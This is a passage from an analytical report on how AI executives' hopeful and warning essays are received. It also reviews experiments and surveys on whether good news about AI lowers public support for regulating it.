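Fifteen months later Amodei published a companion piece about the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027. A national security adviser would worry that the country might have hostile goals of its own, that terrorists might use its citizens to build weapons, and that a dictator or company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country could put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world so fast that it caused other problems. Amodei says he wants to "jolt people awake", mainly American policymakers who deny that AI carries any risk.

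He also warns against "doomerism", meaning the belief that catastrophe is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for using off-putting language and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence, which he thinks provoked a backlash and made the subject partisan. In a footnote, he notes the symmetry with his earlier essay, which objected to prophecies of salvation.

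He writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. Among other things, he wants laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, controls on chip exports to slow autocracies down, and progressive taxation to deal with inequality. He supported two disclosure laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He rejects stopping or substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable", arguing that if one company or every democracy stopped, others would carry on.

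*The Adolescence of Technology* moves from fear to hope. Amodei generally follows each danger with defences against it, and he ends by saying that humanity has the strength to pass the test and has "no time to lose". That mix of confidence and alarm resembles the views of the people most willing to act in the American climate survey. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by contrast, contains little fear. Someone who read only that essay would learn that Amodei worries about AI but almost nothing about why.

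Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people read both essays. The second refers to the first in its opening and again at the end, so its readers at least know that the hopeful one exists, but people who read *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 had to wait fifteen months for the warning. Anyone who read both in order of publication got hope and then fear, which is the reverse of Nabi's usual advice but matches the order that worked in Fernando and colleagues' experiment on ideal societies. After such a long gap, though, few readers are likely to have compared the two pictures unless Amodei reminded them.

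Jack Clark avoided this problem by putting both emotions into one speech. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, he compares people to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a chair or a pile of clothes. When people turn the light on AI, Clark says, they find real creatures, which they can learn to live with only if they admit what the creatures are. He also gives his listeners something to do, which makes the speech closer to a hope appeal than anything in the table. He says people who worry about jobs should force AI companies to share economic data, and people who worry about misaligned AI should force them to publish what they know about it.

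### Assumed safety and inevitable progress

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanks Altman for publishing the essay and says it contains much that is good, but objects that Altman is trying to convince people that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". An Ars Technica writer similarly said that Altman's central thesis seemed to be that AI is "all upside", and that many of his statements sounded more like pitches than attempts to think about the future.

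Solving alignment is the first step in Altman's plan, but he gives it one sentence and no method, much as the contest winners aligned their AI between two entries on a timeline. He also says that the least likely part of the work is over and that most of the path ahead "is now lit". Even the pro-growth newsletter writer fasterplease, a sympathetic reader, took this as reassurance. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, fasterplease sums up the message as "Keep calm and carry on", says that the persuasion starts with the title, and wonders whether the timeline is too cheerful and too short.

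Amodei has a better defence, because his introduction makes clear that he is describing a world where everything goes right. He adds that if AI turns out to be misaligned, "we're back to talking about risks". There is nothing wrong with describing a good future that depends on a condition, provided that readers know the condition and know that it hasn't been met yet. But a reader can easily remember the cure for cancer and forget the condition.

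Critics also complain that the essays make the future sound inevitable. Altman opens by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Amodei says that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humans invented the transistor. Zuckerberg writes that people feared every earlier advance, and that each one left more people sharing in greater prosperity. PauseAI partly blames this kind of reasoning for people's failure to feel the danger of AI.

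Company leaders can fairly answer the charge of fatalism by saying that AI's arrival may be inevitable but its consequences are not, a distinction Amodei makes explicitly. But this answer still rules out a pause, which is one of the main things campaigners ask for. *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that a pause cannot work. This could discourage readers who might have supported one, since fatalists in the climate survey were less willing to act.

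Amodei has since changed his position. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that disclosure laws, export controls and better data on jobs were "not enough" and had only felt like all that was possible. In early December, Puel reported in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (2026) that Amodei was again calling for AI development to slow down, and presented this as an update of his doctrine. Readers who had accepted in January that slowing was untenable would have had to change their minds within a year.

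Few of the essays suggest anything an ordinary reader can do, so readers may like them without feeling moved to act, as happened with Fernando and colleagues' robot city. Company leaders could fairly say that they write for politicians, engineers and investors, who can act. Amodei gives lawmakers a detailed list and tells companies and rich people what he thinks their obligations are. He asks citizens to persuade other citizens that the risks are real and to "band together", which is more than the other essays offer, though much vaguer than asking them to write to a senator about a named bill.

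### Who gains from the essays

Many critics think the essays exist to attract money and staff and to keep regulators away. The evidence is strongest for money, because Altman himself has linked abundance to revenue. In "Abundant Intelligence", a September 2025 post, he wrote that 10 gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth. With too little computing power, people would have to choose between the two. "No one wants to make that choice, so let's go build," he wrote, and a few lines later he called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

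He uses the hope of a cancer cure and of tutors to argue for construction, but his own target in the same post, a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, undermines the dilemma. At that rate, the second 10 gigawatts would arrive ten weeks after the first, so the world would have to put off one of the two benefits only for that long.

TechSpot noted that Zuckerberg's 2025 letter appeared just before Meta's quarterly earnings report. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in his 2026 essay and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram", although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* concludes that the future he describes is mainly good for Meta. Wilkins (2026),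 in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, thinks executives believe a little feel-good messaging will end the public's hostility.

The charge that these essays serve as recruitment is plausible but rests mostly on inference. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter ends by listing Meta's resources, expertise and will to build, which would interest a researcher choosing an employer at least as much as a member of the public.

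The authors' positions on regulation differ too much for one accusation to fit them all. Zuckerberg offers oversight by a board that Meta set up, not by law. Altman wants users to have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" that society decides. Amodei asks for laws that would bind his own company. The two disclosure laws he supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't burden small rivals. The export controls he wants, however, would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Readers can reasonably take that into account, though it doesn't make the controls a bad idea.

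Frightening messages attract the same suspicion. After Clark published his speech, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. From the left, *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) argues that the story of an all-powerful AI going rogue positions Anthropic and OpenAI to make enormous profits. Amodei himself gives this some support. To show that speaking up for regulation had not hurt Anthropic, he wrote that its value had risen more than sixfold in a year of doing so. If both promises and warnings can be good for business, readers can't judge them by who profits and have to check the claims.

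Some critics object more to the tone than to the money. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, treats tech leaders' ideas about the future as an eschatology, a belief about how history ends, and worries that such beliefs shape AI behind closed doors. The New Republic made a similar accusation in its headline *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*. Amodei had warned against this tone in both essays, but he had also predicted that people would be "moved to tears" and called his future "a thing of transcendent beauty", so the criticism has some basis.

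### Trust in the speaker

Readers seem to believe a hopeful message more easily when it comes from someone they expected to be gloomy. In *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, Losey called the essay "a breath of fresh air" partly because Amodei was a scientist known for caution, whereas he saw Altman as a salesman. Amodei's years of talking about risk may therefore have made him more credible when he wrote about benefits, as his worry about propaganda would suggest. However, Losey is only one reader, and an enthusiastic one, and enthusiasts are easily convinced.

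The wider public may doubt AI company leaders' promises of abundance. Warnings sound less like advertising than promises do, yet even warnings from AI company heads left conservatives in the first Engagious groups unconvinced. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, advises business readers to examine each AI chief's motives to understand both his public posturing and his strategy.

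A speaker's conduct can also undermine the message. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* agrees with Zuckerberg that absolute power has never led to safe outcomes, then compares his manifesto with the 2023 memo in which he demanded a leaner Meta. It notes that the memo did not mention responsibility, fairness or human rights.

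Anthropic faced the most prominent accusation of this kind. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei and Altman had signed, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

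Zuckerberg had made a similar point from the opposite position in August, when he wrote that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". Amodei's published answer is that others would build it nearly as fast, so a careful company does more good by joining the race than by staying out. This would justify racing if Anthropic did make the outcome safer, which the statement's signatories doubt. The argument is also hard for outsiders to check, and any competitor could make it.

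Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, says that AI companies are more afraid than ever and that none of them can stop. Herbst cites an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for a political revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Preparing for a disaster is sensible and doesn't prove that anyone expects one. But the mood of "The Gentle Singularity" is very different, and a reader who learned of both might wonder which one reflects what OpenAI's leaders think. This doubt applies less to Amodei and Clark, who have published their fears.

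The Center for AI Safety's statement could weaken Anthropic's warnings as well as its promises. Roniger found that credibility influenced how much risk people saw in her articles, and someone who decides Amodei is a hypocrite may stop listening to him on bioterrorism too. That would be poor reasoning, because a person who races toward a danger may still describe it accurately.

### Effects on readers

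No researcher appears to have measured how any of these essays affects readers. The number of people who opened "The Gentle Singularity" doesn't show whether they finished it hopeful, bored or more worried, and reviews are weak evidence because reviewers are not typical readers. The closest evidence comes from the Engagious script and the German experiments on optimistic articles, neither of which used an essay by a company leader.

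A useful experiment would give people a passage from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a passage from *The Adolescence of Technology*, both, or something unrelated, then measure hope, perceived risk and support for specific laws. To find out how much the effect depends on the speaker, researchers could attribute the passage to Amodei for half the participants and to a university scientist for the other half. They would need roughly 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the passage's effect between the two names.

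## How messages about AI's benefits affect support for regulation

Someone who finishes *Machines of Loving Grace* expecting AI to eliminate most cancers may decide that safety tests would only delay the treatments. Messages about AI's benefits could therefore reduce support for the rules that safety advocates want.

Researchers have tested whether good news about AI weakens support for regulation by giving people such news and then asking their views on rules. The experiments mostly concern everyday benefits and harms in areas such as jobs, schools and electricity, and none measured support for rules designed to prevent an AI catastrophe.

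### Good news that left support unchanged

Researchers at Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 and published the results in Science Communication in 2025. One group of 829 people read a 426-word mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". It described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, better public safety through facial recognition and lessons tailored to each student. Another 877 people read an article of similar length that presented the same topics as dangers, for example students who never learn to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The table shows how far each article moved answers on seven-point scales.

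| Question | Benefits article | Risk article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all future problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

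The second and third rows are identical, and so are their published p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect.) A copying error is more likely than a coincidence, so the size of the effect on support for development is uncertain, though the researchers clearly state its direction.

The benefits article made people like AI more, but it didn't make them think federal rules mattered less or want less caution before new releases. This is the most encouraging result available for safety advocates who want to mention cures.

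This result is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The risk article lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points and raised support for regulation by 0.21 points, or about a quarter of a point for each point that expectations fell. If the benefits article changed support at the same rate, it would have lowered it by about 0.1 points. Judging by the published p-value, the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a fall that small.

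The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so it lost no one this way, which may help explain why it was so much larger. If patient readers support regulation more than impatient ones, this filter would have raised average support in both article groups and could have hidden a small drop in support after the good news.

### A fall that could be chance

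Brodeur and colleagues write in the abstract of their experimental study on AI and the environment that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the full results are less definite.

The 2,142 American participants read a positive text, a negative text or nothing. The positive text said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text said adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland. Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 42.

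Good news lowered that rating by 4.2 points, but the p-value of 0.069 misses the usual 5% threshold, as the researchers acknowledge in the body of the paper. Bad news raised it by 5.4 points, with a p-value of 0.027. Both p-values are one-sided, so they count only gaps in the direction the researchers predicted. A one-sided test is legitimate here because the researchers registered their predictions in advance, but it halves the p-value. The more common two-sided test gives p-values of 0.138 and 0.053, so neither effect is significant at the 5% level.

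The result for the positive text also varies with the source it is credited to and the rule for excluding inattentive people. Support fell by 6.0 points among the half of its readers who saw it credited to a news article, and by 2.5 points among the half who saw it credited to a scientific study. The researchers relaxed their registered exclusion rule because it removed more people from some groups than from others. Under the original rule, the fall after the news version becomes statistically significant.

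Support for regulation was 9.7 points lower among people who read good news about AI than among those who read bad news, a gap far too large to be chance. It is uncertain how much of the gap came from the good news. The best estimate is that good news lowered support by 4.2 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1, so a small loss of support is more likely than none.

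The positive text also undercut the reason for the rule, since people who learn that AI can save energy have some grounds for thinking that AI companies need fewer environmental rules. The promise of a cancer treatment does not show that AI systems will stay under human control, so it gives people less reason to drop safety tests. Good news about safety, such as a report that companies have solved the control problem, would be a closer equivalent to the energy message. Hornsey and Fielding found that good news about carbon emissions left people less motivated than bad news did.

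The positive text had a much larger effect on support for subsidies. Participants became 15.4 points more favourable to government funding for AI-enabled heating and cooling, a policy close to the text's subject. Messages about AI's benefits may increase support for publicly funding AI more than they reduce support for regulating it.

### Why bad news seems to count for more

In both experiments, bad news did more than good news to change people's beliefs about AI's effects and their support for regulation. But in the environmental experiment, good news did more to change views on subsidies and smart appliances. An earlier study, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), found smaller effects in both directions. It surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, well before ChatGPT. Some read a single sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve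 many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 with neither sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, which was about the end of humanity. Only the difference in support between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant. The Georgia State researchers report the same results as 59%, 58% and 55% support for developing AI. The frightening sentence thus lowered support by at most a few percentage points. The study asked about funding, developing and banning AI, but not about regulating it.

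Pictures had no clear effect on their own, but they strengthened the effect of the sentences when the two matched. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence came with images of Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) when the frightening one came with images of the villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

The two German experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues are weaker evidence than they seem, because every participant read an article about either progress or risk and nobody read a neutral one. When readers of the progress article trusted AI more, that article could have raised trust or the risk article could have lowered it. The researchers think fear mattered more than hope in the chatbot experiment because negative feelings guide people's judgements more when they are uncertain, which would give bad news more influence than good news.

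Another explanation, which does not depend on emotion, is that danger is a direct reason for rules, while a benefit is a reason against them only for people who think the rules would get in the way. A patient can be excited about a new drug and still want regulators to test it. If this explanation is right, good news about AI could greatly change what people expect from it but hardly affect their views on regulation, as in the Georgia State results.

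The negative text may instead have been stronger. In the environmental experiment, the positive text covered only buildings, while the negative text covered AI in general and named ChatGPT. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this could explain why only the negative text changed other opinions, lowering people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points. The effects on support for regulation fit this explanation well. The positive text improved people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points and lowered support for regulation by 4.2, while the negative text worsened that view by 29.4 points and raised support by 5.4. In both cases, support changed by about 0.2 points for each point of change in people's view of AI's environmental impact.

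If that ratio is real, benefit messages do reduce support for regulation. Their effect is smaller because they do less to change what people believe, and a more convincing benefit message would reduce support more. The Georgia State result is compatible with both this explanation and the drug-testing one, so the evidence doesn't settle which is right.

Bad news had more effect on support for regulation than good news did, and the limits of the scale can't explain the difference. Support starts high, which leaves more room for good news to lower it than for bad news to raise it, so the scale should have made good news look more powerful.

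### Benefits and risks in one message

Most safety advocates who mention benefits would mention dangers too. The Georgia State researchers note that few studies have tested good and bad arguments about AI against each other. A large test with a question about government action has since appeared. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three short speeches by an invented politician about AI and automation, or no speech:

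- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain, gave both sets of predictions, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

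Everyone was then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The table shows the change in percentage points after each speech.

| Speech | All | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 |

The three overall effects are statistically significant, but the country results for Germany, for the optimistic speech in Italy and for the balanced speech in the United States are not.

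Across the three countries, a speech that combined benefits with risks increased demand for government action, but by 2.7 points less than the speech about risks alone, a difference only about twice its standard error. The speech that left out the risks reduced demand. A campaigner who adds benefits to a warning might lose some support compared with the warning alone, but would probably still do better than by saying nothing.

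Bad news had a much larger effect than good news overall, but among Americans the optimistic speech lowered demand for regulation almost as much as the pessimistic one raised it. The researchers found no significant difference between countries, so this may be chance. Even so, American safety advocates shouldn't assume that optimistic messages won't reduce support for regulation. Participants in the Engagious groups did not believe the extravagant promises in the techno-optimistic script, but a politician who promises more productive work may be easier to believe.

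As well as listing benefits, the optimistic speech argued against restrictions, promising that technology would be "not stopped because of misplaced fears". That line, rather than the promise of jobs, may have caused some of the fall in support. A safety advocate describing the same benefits would leave that argument out.

"Intervene" is also a vague word, since subsidising AI is a form of intervention. When participants chose specific policies from a list, all three speeches slightly increased support for constraining large technology companies through stronger regulation or breaking up monopolies. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, the increase was 2.4 points after the optimistic speech, 2.5 after the pessimistic one and 4.8 after the balanced one. The optimistic speech made people less likely to say that politicians should act, but slightly more likely to choose a form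 of regulation.

Reading any speech may have prompted people to think about the subject and tick more boxes. Dropouts could also have contributed, because people who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and some gave up. But the main results held after the researchers adjusted for differences in age, education, income and similar characteristics.

The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic about AI and jobs. Someone who expected mass unemployment has one less reason to want government intervention after hearing that new jobs are coming. A purely hopeful message may therefore reduce support for regulation most among worried readers, and safety advocates would expect much of their support to come from this group.

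Two smaller experiments also combined good and bad news about AI, though neither included questions about regulation. Bingaman and colleagues gave 473 people both the hopeful and the frightening sentence, in random order. Support for AI averaged 2.55, which was between the averages for the two sentences shown separately and not significantly different from either. The order made no difference. In an earlier experiment for a University of Delaware master's thesis, students who read an article presenting AI as both progress and a runaway danger felt stronger positive emotions.

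### Signing a petition

Battiston and colleagues also measured whether participants were willing to act themselves, by offering them three real Change.org petitions, one to match each speech. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one. The optimistic speech lowered that share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced speech by 3.5, while the pessimistic speech made no significant difference.

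In the United States, the optimistic speech made people 5.2 points less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, which matched the speech about protecting workers, and the balanced speech reduced willingness by 4.4 points. A message with both benefits and risks can therefore persuade people that politicians should act and still make them less willing to sign a petition. Uncertainty may be part of the reason, since the balanced speaker opened by saying that nobody knows how things will turn out. That would be a problem for honest warnings about AI catastrophe, which usually involve uncertainty too. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign on the website, too few to show whether the speeches affected actual signing.

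The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in policy preferences. With roughly 750 people per group, they would probably have missed a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points, and Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen in the meantime. The optimistic speech had lowered demand for regulation by only 2.6 points, so a single hopeful essay is unlikely to do lasting harm to support for it. But company leaders publish such essays repeatedly, and every experiment here tested a single exposure.

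## Whether people excited about AI oppose regulating it

Experiments on benefit messages test how one piece of good news about AI affects people's views. Surveys can show whether people who were excited about AI before any campaigner reached them want fewer rules than everyone else.

### How excited and how worried people are

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2025, 10% of 5,023 American adults were more excited, 50% were more concerned and 38% felt both equally. A year later, the figures were 9%, 52% and 37% among 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026).

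In November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, 18% were more excited than concerned and 37% were more concerned than excited. Nearly all the rise in concern came soon after the release of ChatGPT, when the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. That share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, although Pew Research Center reports that concern is still rising among young adults.

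In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 Americans about AI's impact over the next ten years. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% expected a positive impact on the country, 42% a negative one and 32% an equal mixture. Medical research was the only one of seven areas where most people (57%) expected good effects, followed by government effectiveness at 24%. On regulation, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Since 57% and 65% add up to 122%, at least 22% of respondents must have both expected good effects on medical research and said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

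Americans' optimism about AI in medical research does not extend to medical care. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% of Americans are uncomfortable with AI doing things like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable. Americans are also split on whether AI would improve patients' health. A hopeful message about new medicines therefore appeals to a more widely shared hope than one about AI doctors. But when Pew asked people in 2025 why they rated AI's benefits as high, only 13% gave health, medicine or scientific research as their main reason, while 41% said AI would make people more efficient.

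### Why excitement and concern need separate questions

People with both great hopes and great fears for AI may answer Pew's question the same way as people who are mildly curious and mildly uneasy. A single scale from opportunity to risk has the same weakness.

Pew partly solved this in 2025 by also asking people to rate AI's benefits and risks for society in two separate questions. A quarter rated the benefits high or very high, and 57% did the same for the risks.

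*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. Respondents separately rated how risky and how beneficial AI will be for society, each on a five-point scale. For risk, 48.6% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 25.5% for benefit. But 85.6% thought AI would be at least somewhat risky and 75% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60.6% expected both.

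The age groups show what a single scale would miss.

| Age | Top two answers for risk | Top two answers for benefit | Benefit minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 57.4% | 23.6% | −33.8 |
| 26–35 | 52.7% | 30.5% | −22.2 |
| 36–64 | 47.3% | 26.9% | −20.4 |
| 65 and over | 44.1% | 20.0% | −24.1 |

People aged 26 to 35 were more likely than people over 65 to expect large risks and also more likely to expect large benefits. Subtracting one percentage from the other hides this difference, because the result is almost the same for both groups. These are group percentages, so they don't show how many individuals expected both.

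### What optimists want from government

The Annenberg survey gives the most direct comparison. Among people who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected an equal mixture of good and bad and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Optimists were therefore less likely to want more regulation, but most of the very positive group (53%) thought the current level was about right, and at most about 4% could have thought it was too much. That group made up only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people, so its figures could be off by 10 points.

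Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a poll of 2,840 registered voters, also suggests that most people who are optimistic about AI support regulating it. In the poll, 48% said AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and only 9% wanted minimal regulation. Even if everyone in that 9% was an optimist, at least 39 of every 48 optimists, or about four in five, wanted the government to regulate AI to some degree.

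Before ChatGPT existed, 82% of the 2,000 Americans in one survey already agreed that AI and robots need careful management. But people can agree to "some regulation" or "careful management" without giving anything up, so these answers don't show whether an enthusiast would accept a rule that delayed a product they wanted.

### What predicts support for regulation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* analysed answers from 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 out of 7. The researchers, Lundgren and Tallberg, estimated how far agreement differed between groups of people who were alike on the survey's other measures.

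| Comparison | Difference in support (points) |
|---|---|
| Sees AI mainly as a risk, compared with mainly as an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Chose the middle of that scale, compared with mainly as an opportunity | −0.21 |
| Answered all three factual questions about AI correctly, compared with those who did not | +0.26 |
| High education, compared with low | +0.66 |
| Aged 65 or over, compared with 18–34 | +0.60 |
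| High trust in technology firms, compared with low | +0.13 (could be chance) |
| Left-wing, compared with centre | +0.09 (could be chance) |
| Right-wing, compared with centre | −0.04 (could be chance) |

Perceived risk and knowledge of AI predicted support for regulation, while ideology and trust in technology firms did not clearly do so. The estimate for trust was slightly positive, though one would expect a negative estimate if people who trust the industry wanted it left unregulated.

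People in the middle of the scale supported regulation less than people who saw AI as an opportunity. This may be because the middle includes people with no opinion, who have little reason to want rules. Careless answers may also explain it. About 39% of respondents failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, and someone who ticks the middle box throughout will appear neutral about both AI and regulating it.

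*Understanding support for AI regulation* measured specific beliefs about AI's benefits and beliefs about its danger in telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. It used the interviews to build a Bayesian network, a model of which answers help to predict others. When asked whether AI developments were a risk or an opportunity, 42% said a risk, 37% an opportunity and 21% both. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI.

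Whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity explained 0.0% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Whether they believed AI will bring major benefits in healthcare also explained 0.0%. People's views of the European Union's planned AI rules explained 32.9%. Modelled support was 93% among people who thought those rules weren't strict enough, 92% among those who thought them appropriate and 73% among those who thought them too strict.

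The researchers also built a network for people who saw an opportunity in AI, including those who also saw a risk. In this network, only people's view of the EU rules predicted support for legal requirements, and none of the benefits they mentioned did. In the network for people who saw a risk, the party they intended to vote for also predicted support. The researchers conclude that optimists judge regulation by the content of the policy.

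That may be right, but *Understanding support for AI regulation* offers only limited evidence for it. Thinking that rules are too strict is close to not wanting rules, so one answer was almost certain to predict the other. Since 90% of respondents favoured regulation, there was also little variation to explain. And 77% had not heard of the EU rules, so many probably formed their opinion during the call.

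Optimists were modestly less likely to want tougher rules. In the model, 26% of people who strongly agreed that AI will make everyday life easier found the EU rules not strict enough, compared with 39% of those who strongly disagreed. Most of that gap arose because optimists were more likely to find the rules appropriate (53% against 43%). They were only slightly more likely to find them too strict (13% against 10%). In the Annenberg survey, too, optimists were more content with existing rules but seldom hostile to them.

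### Separating excitement from a lack of concern

Excited people may be less keen on new rules simply because they worry less. Researchers can check this with a survey that measures excitement, concern and support for regulation separately. In an invented example, excitement correlates −0.20 with support, concern correlates +0.40 with support, and excitement correlates −0.40 with concern.

Looking at excitement alone, researchers would conclude that excited people support regulation somewhat less. To compare people who are equally concerned, they calculate the standardised coefficient for excitement with concern held constant:

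(−0.20 − (0.40 × −0.40)) / (1 − 0.40²) = (−0.20 + 0.16) / 0.84 ≈ −0.05

The 0.16 is the part of the link between excitement and support that exists because excited people tend to be less concerned. Dividing by 0.84 adjusts for the overlap between excitement and concern. The same method gives a coefficient of about +0.38 for concern. In this example, excitement has almost no link with support once concern is held constant.

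The result depends heavily on how closely the two feelings are related. The table changes only that correlation.

| Correlation between excitement and concern | Coefficient for excitement |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.16 |
| −0.40 | −0.05 |
| −0.60 | +0.06 |

Researchers can't work out this correlation from a question that makes people choose between excitement and concern, so the two need separate questions. If a survey measures concern only roughly, holding it constant removes too little of its effect, and the link between excitement and support for regulation looks more negative than it is.

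If the invented coefficients described causes, a message that made people 0.3 standard deviations more excited without changing their concern would lower support for regulation by about 0.01 standard deviations. A message that reduced their concern by the same amount would lower support by about 0.11. Campaigners would then risk little support by describing cures, but much more by implying that the danger had passed.

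### Why surveys cannot show what excitement would do

People who are excited about AI differ from others in some ways that also affect their views on regulation. People over 65 were the least likely to expect large benefits in the Wisconsin survey, and that age group supported regulation much more than people under 35 in the seven-country study. Age alone could therefore make enthusiasm appear linked to opposition to regulation. Education would have the opposite effect, because American graduates were more likely than people without any college education to expect large benefits (27.8% against 20.8%), and highly educated people in the seven countries were more supportive of regulation.

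Views on AI's benefits and on regulation also differ by party. In the Verasight poll, 53% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats said the benefits outweigh the harms, while 54% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats wanted significant regulation. A video about cancer research might make a Democrat more excited about AI without changing their party, so it might not reduce their support for regulation.

Good regulation could also make people excited about AI, since those who trust the government to keep AI under control may feel free to be excited about it. A survey taken on one day would show only that excited people are satisfied with the rules.

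The experiments on benefit messages are therefore better evidence of a hopeful message's effect than any comparison between excited and worried people.

### Accepting rules but rejecting a pause

Most of these surveys asked about regulation in general, and people who accept it may still reject a pause or a ban. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of Americans and distinguished "softer" measures, such as slowing AI development, from "stronger" ones, such as banning some AI systems. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of both, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less supportive of restrictions.

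That differs from the seven-country study, where trust in technology firms did not lower support for regulation. The two studies asked different questions in different years, but both results make sense if people who trust the industry accept rules for it but object to stopping it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also found that members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to discouraging or banning AI systems capable of having experiences. People who use a technology more aren't necessarily more excited about it, though the two probably often go together.

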